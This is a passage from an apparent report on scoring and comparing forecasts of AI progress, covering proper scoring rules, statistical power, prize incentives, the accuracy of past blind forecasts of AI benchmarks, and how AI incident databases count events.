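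The CRPS suits teams whose models produce a full distribution or thousands of simulated outcomes. Most organisers collect only a few quantiles, and for these Bracher and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemiology. The calculation starts with single intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, the interval score is its width plus a penalty for missing:

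interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the result to the interval)

The distance is zero if the result falls inside. The WIS then combines K intervals with the median, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

Take the incident forecast from the calendar example, with the values 110, 150, 180, 220 and 310 at the 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent levels. Its 50 per cent interval is 150 to 220, and its 90 per cent interval is 110 to 310. Suppose the database lists 250 incidents:

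- The median is 70 away from the result, which contributes ½ × 70 = 35.
- The 50 per cent interval is 70 wide and misses by 30. Its score is 70 + 4 × 30 = 190, which contributes 0.25 × 190 = 47.5.
- The 90 per cent interval is 200 wide and contains the result, which contributes 0.05 × 200 = 10.

The total is 92.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 37. A more confident team with the same median might have forecast 155, 170, 180, 190 and 205, which would get a worse score of 59. If the count had been 185, the confident team would have had the better score, 4 against 12. The WIS therefore rewards narrow intervals only when the outcome falls in or near them.

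The log score also works for numbers if teams submit full distributions, as they do on Metaculus, but it needs the probability density at the result, which a handful of quantiles doesn't provide. It can also rank forecasts differently from the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, the first with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the second with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets the better log score because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190, while the second gets the better WIS because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were of hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, because its pessimistic scenario had 128 beds and the first's had 118. The same reasoning supports using the WIS for incident counts, where the size of an error matters.

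One weakness of the WIS for a comparison about AI is that it uses each question's own units, so an error of 50 incidents would far outweigh an error of five points on a benchmark. The organiser can divide each question's scores by a typical size of change, fixed in advance. They should not divide by a baseline forecast's actual error, because that error depends on the outcome and using it can make the score improper.

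The other weakness is that WIS can miss differences in how teams forecast extreme results. Two teams with the same five quantiles get the same WIS, even if one thinks 1,000 incidents are possible and the other doesn't. Collecting more detail helps only partly. Waghmare and Ziegel cite proofs that proper scores cannot assess the tails of distributions, and that for any forecast there is another with very different extremes and almost the same expected score. An organiser who cares whether incidents reach 1,000 should ask that as a separate yes-or-no question.

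### Scores relative to a baseline and to other entrants

A log score of 0.511 means little to most readers. Metaculus therefore converts log scores into two kinds of points, for which higher is better. Metaculus defines its baseline score for a yes-or-no question as:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50 per cent earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

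peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the other forecasters)

If the event in the three-team example happens, the scores are:

| Team | Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +85 | +95 |
| B | 0.6 | +26 | +35 |
| C | 0.2 | −132 | −130 |

The baseline score doesn't depend on who else takes part, so it can show whether a team's record improves. But it compares each forecast with a 50 per cent guess, which Metaculus acknowledges is easy to beat. Many questions about incidents concern events that probably won't happen. A team that gives each event a 5 per cent chance, without any research, earns 93 points every time the answer is no.

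A rule such as "the trend continues" is a more demanding baseline. If that rule had given the event a 70 per cent chance, its Brier score would be 0.09. Team A's score would be 0.08 better than the rule's and Team B's 0.07 worse, although both teams have positive baseline scores. Subtracting the rule's Brier score from a team's keeps the scoring proper, because the team's forecast cannot change the rule's score.

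Peer scores correct for difficulty, since a surprising outcome hurts everyone who answered the question. They always add up to zero, so a positive score only means that a team did better than the others. If Team C had not entered, Team B's peer score would have been −41 instead of +35, with the same forecast and outcome. Epidemiologists similarly compare models in pairs by taking the ratio of their average WIS, then average each model's ratios (*EpiFlow* uses the geometric mean). Because such measures depend on who takes part, an organiser should also publish a score relative to a fixed baseline.

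### Telling skill from luck

The fairest way to compare two teams is a paired comparison, which averages the differences between their scores on the questions both answered. If an unexpected delay worsens both teams' scores, the subtraction removes most of the shared effect. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The average plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the interval contains zero, the data do not show which team is better. Serafini and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the organiser can decline to name a winner.

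In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots. On 99 shared questions, the bots scored an average of 1.25 points worse, with an interval from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better. The professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The width of the interval implies that the difference varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, a comparison would need roughly 1,650 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the true gap were 1.25 points.

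Larger differences in skill also take many questions to detect. Metaculus Journal's *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* used a simulation to compare a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with forecasters who made random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a paired test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24 per cent of the time. These figures are optimistic because the simulated questions were independent of one another.

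The usual confidence interval assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few large penalties dominate, as they can under the log score. A bootstrap interval avoids this assumption. A computer draws 60 questions at random from a contest of 60, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between the teams. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Aitchison and colleagues report no such intervals for their 113 questions. They treat their ranking of AI models' contributions as robust and the sizes of those contributions as indicative. But some of the gaps are around one point, and without intervals nobody can tell whether the ranking would hold for a different set of questions.

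Bootstrapping only resamples the data, so if none of the 60 events happened, none of the 10,000 samples will contain one that did, and the interval will be far too narrow.

Questions that share a cause create another false impression of precision. Suppose ten questions ask whether a company's next model will pass ten different tests by October. If the company postpones the release, all ten resolve as no. A team that guessed the delay wins ten times for one correct judgement. Statisticians estimate the effective number of questions with the formula:

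effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where n is the total, m is the number of questions per cause and r is the correlation between the score differences within a group. For 60 questions in six groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11.

One remedy is to bootstrap whole groups of questions, so that the ten questions about the delayed model enter or leave a sample together. This is still unreliable with only six groups, and the organiser does better to write questions whose outcomes have more varied causes. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated. Such weights, like the scoring rule, should be fixed before the outcomes are known. Standard tests do not solve the problem either. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test, the most common test for comparing forecasts, has no widely accepted extension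 for forecasts that depend on one another across places or series.

Differences due to chance also become more common as more teams enter. Ten teams make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would find about two "significant" differences. The organiser can either name in advance the few comparisons that matter, or test every pair and require stronger evidence for each.

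### Why rare events are hard

Many of the outcomes people most want to forecast are unlikely in any one year. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 per cent. Team A says 1 per cent and Team B says 0.1 per cent. Team B understates the risk tenfold, yet it gets a slightly better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 99 times out of 100.

Serafini and colleagues give the formulas needed to find how many questions would separate the teams. Let d₁ be Team B's penalty minus Team A's if the event happens, and d₀ the same difference if it doesn't. With a true chance of 0.01, the average difference is 0.01 × d₁ + 0.99 × d₀, and its standard deviation on a single question is √(0.01 × 0.99) × (d₁ − d₀). By a normal approximation, a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power then needs about:

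n = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ average difference)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference if the event happens (d₁) | 0.017901 | 2.302585 |
| Difference if it doesn't (d₀) | −0.000099 | −0.009050 |
| Average difference | 0.000081 | 0.014067 |
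| Standard deviation | 0.001791 | 0.230005 |
| Questions needed | about 3,800 | about 2,100 |
| Events expected among them | 38 | 21 |

A contest with 60 such questions a year would take 64 years under the Brier score and 35 under the log score.

The log score does better here because its break-even point is further below the true rate of 1 per cent, and so easier to exceed. When every question gets the same two forecasts, the result depends only on how often the events happen. Team A leads under the Brier score if more than 0.55 per cent of them happen, but under the log score the threshold is only 0.39 per cent. If Team B were right and the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the Brier score would do better, requiring about 390 questions by the same formula, compared with 920 for the log score. Even those figures are unreliable, because each implies less than one expected event, which is too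 few for a normal approximation.

The figures of 3,800 and 2,100 are for independent questions about events that all have the same chance of happening. In a real set, the chances would differ and be unknown, and some events would share causes, which would usually raise the number of questions needed. The normal approximation is tolerable but not exact with 21 or 38 expected events.

The organiser can challenge Team B more quickly by testing whether its 0.1 per cent forecast is credible than by comparing scores. If Team B is right, the chance of seeing two or more events in 300 independent questions is under 4 per cent. If the true chance of each event is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing two or more is 80 per cent. Three hundred questions could therefore be enough to reject Team B's claim, and at 60 questions a year that takes five years instead of several decades. This is a narrower finding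 than a better average score, because it doesn't show that Team A's forecasts are good.

Organisers can also ask about more frequent events, such as the failures that might lead to a disaster. These questions test whether a team understands the early steps, though the team may still be wrong about the last step. For outcomes that can't be checked in time, some tournaments use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

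### Unclear answers

Organizers usually annul a question for every team if it has no clear answer. When Metaculus compared bots with professionals, it left out questions that it had annulled or that had other resolution problems.

Annulling questions causes problems if annulment is related to the outcome. Suppose a question asks whether a model will pass a test, and the organiser annuls it if no result is published. Companies may be less willing to publish bad results, so the remaining questions would resolve as yes too often, and optimistic teams would look better than they are. Teams that foresee this will also forecast the chance that the model passes given that somebody publishes the result, instead of the overall chance that it passes. The organiser can prevent both problems by stating in the question how it will resolve if no result is published, for instance that the answer is no unless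 the named laboratory publishes a pass by 30 November.

When the resolvers still can't agree, the organiser can score the disputed question both ways. In the three-team example, Team A has the best Brier score if the answer is yes and Team C if it is no. The dispute matters only if the overall ranking changes, in which case the organiser should publish both rankings.

### Prizes that reward extreme forecasts

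A proper score encourages honesty only in teams that want the best expected score. Most contests give a prize or a title to whoever comes first, and a team that wants to come first may do better by exaggerating its forecasts.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80 per cent by her own estimate. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but the prize doesn't depend on it. Andrew Landgraf described a similar strategy after winning a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for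 machine-learning competitions. He said he had modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can make honesty strictly the best policy if its rules always pick the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. A team can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but such rules can respond in only finitely many ways, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts bring a better chance. With n teams, and with accuracy measured as 1 minus the Brier score, each team's chance of winning is:

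chance = (1/n) × (1 + own accuracy − average accuracy of the others)

If the event in the three-team example happens, Team A gets a 46 per cent chance, Team B 39 per cent and Team C 15 per cent. Each team maximises its chance by reporting its true belief, because that maximises its expected accuracy.

The worst team may win this lottery. A second version reduces this risk by holding one draw per question and giving the prize to the team that wins the most draws. As the number of questions grows, the best team becomes almost certain to win. However, this version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change a team's forecasts on the others, which is not the case for questions about the same model release.

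Metaculus divides its prize money among forecasters whose peer scores add up to a positive total, in proportion to the square of that total. Metaculus describes this as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. With few or related questions, squaring may still encourage gambling, because an even chance of 0 or 200 points has the same average as a certain 100 points, but its average square is twice as high.

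For a comparison with a handful of AI forecasting teams, it seems simplest to pay every team according to its score. Witkowski and colleagues note that contests instead offer one large prize because it attracts more publicity and costs less to administer. Neither reason is strong when there are only a few teams. A company may also value first place in a published table more than any payment. The organiser can weaken that incentive by publishing confidence intervals and listing teams as tied when the evidence doesn't show which is better.

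A proper score can become improper when the organiser averages it over time. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20 per cent chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5 per cent chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24 per cent this week and 5 per cent afterwards. If scoring stops when the question resolves, Alex can do better by forecasting 99 per cent this week, because a firing this week would end the question with a nearly perfect score. This raises the expected baseline score from 36 to 68. Metaculus removes the advantage by averaging over the whole planned period and counting the days after an early resolution as zero. The expected score is then 56 for the honest forecast and 48 for the exaggerated one. Questions about whether an AI model will reach a given score by a deadline have the same structure, because they can resolve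 early only as yes. A staged comparison avoids the problem if it scores one forecast per round, made on a fixed date.

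## How accurate have blind forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Forecasters in 2022 badly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at mathematics and reading tests. A different group came close on most of the benchmarks they predicted for 2025. Nearly all of these people forecast, or were scored, as individuals, so the results cannot show whether one modelling team forecasts better than another. The main exception is a statistical study that one research team published almost a year before its predictions came due.

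### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a four-stage forecasting tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament began. Each person first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. In the last stage, the teams also exchanged views with other teams.

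The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its series of posts on the project. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Participants suggested possible reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another commenter put the drop-out rate at 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. The tournament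 is therefore a weak test of whether discussion between rival groups improves forecasts.

It is a better test of the forecasts themselves. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and four of these concerned well-known tests of AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened:

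| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the other group on all four questions. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because all four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, and that single unexpected development could account for most of the failure. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, the four questions would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

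Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters tied because the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, where both were too optimistic and experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Since experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, part of their lead on AI may reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect rapid progress in their own subject.

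Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of their forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual, but it also did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the result is a poor guide to AI benchmarks, where "no change" would have missed all of the improvement.

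More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

An earlier contest, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind, produced a similar surprise. Sarma and colleagues recount that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the results fell in "the far right tail" of their predicted distributions. This is a more serious error than a median that is too low, because forecasters who are unsure should spread probability over a wide range of scores, and these forecasters had left almost none for the scores that occurred. But the 2022 tournament also included MATH, so the two contests partly reflect the same leap in mathematical ability.

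### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, invited its readers to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table below covers every question that asked for a quantity. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets include o3's results.

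| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
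| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench the median was 20 points too low, and on SWE-bench Verified it was 7 points too high. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when it put the outcome at 66.3 per cent. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6 per cent, which makes the error nearly 13 points.

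The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median of the forecasts made before o3 appeared was around 30 per cent below the outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10 per cent above it. The combined forecast was close to the outcome, and more accurate than either group's. An organiser who set a single information date would have kept the two groups separate. The later group also started from OpenAI's own measurement of 24 per cent, whereas Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final answer, gave o3 18.7 per cent at best.

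About 40 per cent of the people who answered the benchmark questions also gave a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained the result varied from 70 per cent for Cybench to 87 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81 per cent across the five benchmarks. That average is very close to the intended 80 per cent, but it rests on only five outcomes, because all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same result. On revenue, only 58 per cent of the ranges contained the answer.

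Some respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error on Cybench. Some called the benchmark hard but did not extrapolate from the recent trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. A low forecast of a published score may therefore come from someone who expects rapid progress but limited disclosure.

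The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. One reason is that the $4.7 billion starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when more recent figures would have given a total of about $6.4 billion. Even with the higher starting value, the forecast would still have been too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

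The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. The median forecasts on the other three had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to conclude that the respondents had no skill. The respondents also had to predict how OpenAI would judge its own models, not just what the models could do.

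A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, although by only two points on SWE-bench Verified if it started from o3's score. It would have been more accurate on public concern, which hardly moved. For benchmarks, extending the trend is a more demanding comparison.

### A statistical forecast of the same benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a sophisticated version of that rule in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In February 2025, after comparing six statistical methods on past data, they predicted January 2026 scores on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four used the date or computing power to predict a measure of general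 ability, then used that measure to predict the score.

The method they chose for their forecasts used a model's Elo rating as that measure. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two AI models and choose the better one, and the site converts their choices into ratings, much as chess organisations do with the results of games. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models over time, and then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

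rating = a × release date + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d)))

The data determine the values of a, b, c and d. Under the second equation, a model's score rises fastest near 50 per cent and slows as it approaches 100. Equal steps in rating might raise it from 50 per cent to 73, then 88, then 95. For RE-Bench, where a model can score above 1, Pimpale and colleagues set the curve's upper limit at 1.67.

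Pimpale and colleagues tested the six methods on 38 models, which they sorted by release date and divided into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The Elo method had a root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, of 9.5 percentage points on the leading models. Predicting directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points. The most accurate method, which replaced the Elo rating with a summary of each model's scores on several benchmarks, had an error of 8.2 points. The team still chose Elo because Chatbot Arena had ratings for almost all the leading models.

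These tests were not blind, since the researchers could see how all six methods had performed before choosing one. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, as Pimpale and colleagues point out, so the tests provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The predictions for January 2026 were blind, and the end-of-2025 scores that Epoch AI collected make it possible to check them:

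| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two predictions in the Pimpale column are for models whose users have worked hard to improve their performance with better prompts, tools and software. Such work makes a large difference. With a simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that a simple set-up would achieve 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 55 per cent on Cybench in January 2026. Those predictions can't be checked against published results, because companies usually report results from more elaborate systems. Checking them would require running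 newer models in the original set-up.

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the statistical method and the survey produced nearly the same forecasts, with nearly the same errors. Their agreement was weak evidence that either was right, because some survey respondents had argued, much as the method's equations assume, that scores rise quickly once a benchmark enters the steep part of an S-curve.

The two forecasts differed most clearly on RE-Bench, where the survey's median was almost exact and the statistical forecast was 0.4 too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They fitted their equations mostly to models that had improved through larger training runs, so the equations could not anticipate the gains from "reasoning" models such as o3, which do more computation before answering. Survey respondents who made high forecasts for RE-Bench often mentioned reasoning models.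 The suppliers of the RE-Bench data had also made little effort to get the best performance from each model, which would lower the statistical forecast further. The outcome is itself limited because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would score 1 on RE-Bench, which would match human experts. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. If the score of 1.13 counts, models reached that level at least a year before the central date, but still within the interval. The forecasters deserve little credit for that, because an interval of almost eight years would have covered most people's guesses.

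### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The survey's respondents were volunteers who mostly followed AI closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader exercise of the same name, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and superforecasters, and it also surveys the public. There appears to be no full report on the panel's accuracy yet, but events have already overtaken some of its forecasts.

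LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after they made these forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

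A reader who commented on the post was less impressed, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but not all the same one, and between them they had solved three. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems and their error to about three. The forecast was still too low, and according to the institute the question will resolve at 33 per cent or more. But the experts' misjudgement was smaller than it looks in percentage points.

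A second forecast uses a measure developed by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That already exceeded the public's median, and a further improvement of 10 per cent would exceed the experts'.

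The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the new result. These late answers were not fully blind, and they would tend to make the panel look more accurate than it was. The question's resolution also depends on METR's schedule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may take some time to measure a new model or may not measure it at all. A model released in the autumn could exceed 3.5 hours without a published figure to show it, unless the resolution rules allow another source.

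Superforecasters are sometimes less sceptical than experts about AI progress. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the median expert. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower progress than experts on all four of the AI tests.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

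People who follow AI often say that forecasters always underestimate it, and there are many examples. Besides the cases above, Metaculus asked professional forecasters in early 2025 whether one of its forecasting bots would finish in the top 100 of a quarterly contest. They had seen the bots ranked 277th and 299th and gave this a 0.7 per cent chance, but a bot did finish in the top 100. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and created the Biological Anchors model, came third in the AI Digest survey, but she was also too cautious. About a month after making new forecasts on 14 January 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

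Forecasters have also overestimated progress, so the claim is false as a general rule. Both the survey and the statistical method overestimated SWE-bench Verified. So did *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A forum comment by tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the best score was 75 per cent when the scenario's trend implied 85. That is a weak source, but the year-end score of 80.9 per cent was still below that. In Epoch AI's analysis of FrontierMath, the writer admits that in May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50 per cent by December, but it reached 40.7. He thinks he read too much into o3's sudden improvement, which suggests that a recent leap may lead forecasters to expect another.

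The AI Digest survey covers too few benchmarks to show how often forecasts are too high or too low. Its median forecast was below the outcome on four of the five benchmarks, but two of those gaps were tiny. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four out of five would still be too low 19 per cent of the time.

Different people took part in 2022 and 2025, so comparing their forecasts cannot show whether forecasters learned from their mistakes. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Most of those with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less. People who expect rapid progress will look accurate in a year of rapid progress, whether or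 not they understand its causes. The panel's experts, whose median date for AGI is 2050 if it arrives this century, still gave low forecasts at the end of 2025.

A comparison within the survey complicates this explanation. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Beliefs about when such machines would arrive therefore did not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones within this group. But few respondents were real sceptics, since 90 per cent expected such machines by 2040. The experts in the 2022 tournament were not a random sample either. They underestimated progress even though about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

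The timing of the checks creates a further bias towards finding underestimates. When a question asks for the highest score by a deadline, a new record can show at any time that a forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline has passed. Similarly, the Olympiad question resolved in 2025 because AI systems reached gold-medal standard that year. If they had failed, it would have stayed open and not been among the 38 questions that the institute scored. Early tallies will therefore contain too many cases in which AI advanced faster than expected. An organiser can correct for this by comparing forecasts only after every question with the same deadline has closed, which for the panel's predictions about 2026 means waiting until 31 December.

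## Can counts of AI incidents be forecast and checked?

Unlike a benchmark score, which comes from a test that can be run again, an incident count depends on which events a database's editors or software include. Several researchers have published forecasts of such counts since 2025. Readers can check the predicted number of entries against a later copy of the same database, but that number doesn't measure the amount of harm.

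### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, and its editors group the reports on each event under one incident number. The numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies on software instead. It collects news through a service called Event Registry, and one event can have several articles (OECD, 2025). In September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the total in the AI Incident Database.

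The two also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's monitor classes potential dangers as hazards but includes them in its headline total. AI-generated text also helps justify these classifications. In the OECD entry on malicious code for industrial control systems, for example, it explains why the event is an incident and not merely a hazard.

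The monitor and the AI Incident Database also differ in how they decide whether two articles describe the same incident. The monitor groups articles about an event within a four-day window. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice and the family sues three weeks later, the monitor can count the lawsuit as a second incident, while an editor at the AI Incident Database could add it to the first. Forecasting the monitor's total therefore requires predicting how long stories stay in the news as well as how often incidents happen.

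A single entry in an incident database can cover one case or many. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, which described one case each, and 12 for 2025, which described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total because some summarised a problem across many users. Entries rose sixfold and cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much the chatbots' behaviour changed.

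Both databases depend largely on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such records contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

### Three reasons a count can rise

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

The recorded count of AI incidents can rise even when a type of system becomes safer. If people use the system twice as much as last year, each use is 20 per cent less likely to cause harm, and journalists report 15 per cent of the harms instead of 10, the recorded count rises to 2.4 times last year's (2 × 0.8 × 1.5).

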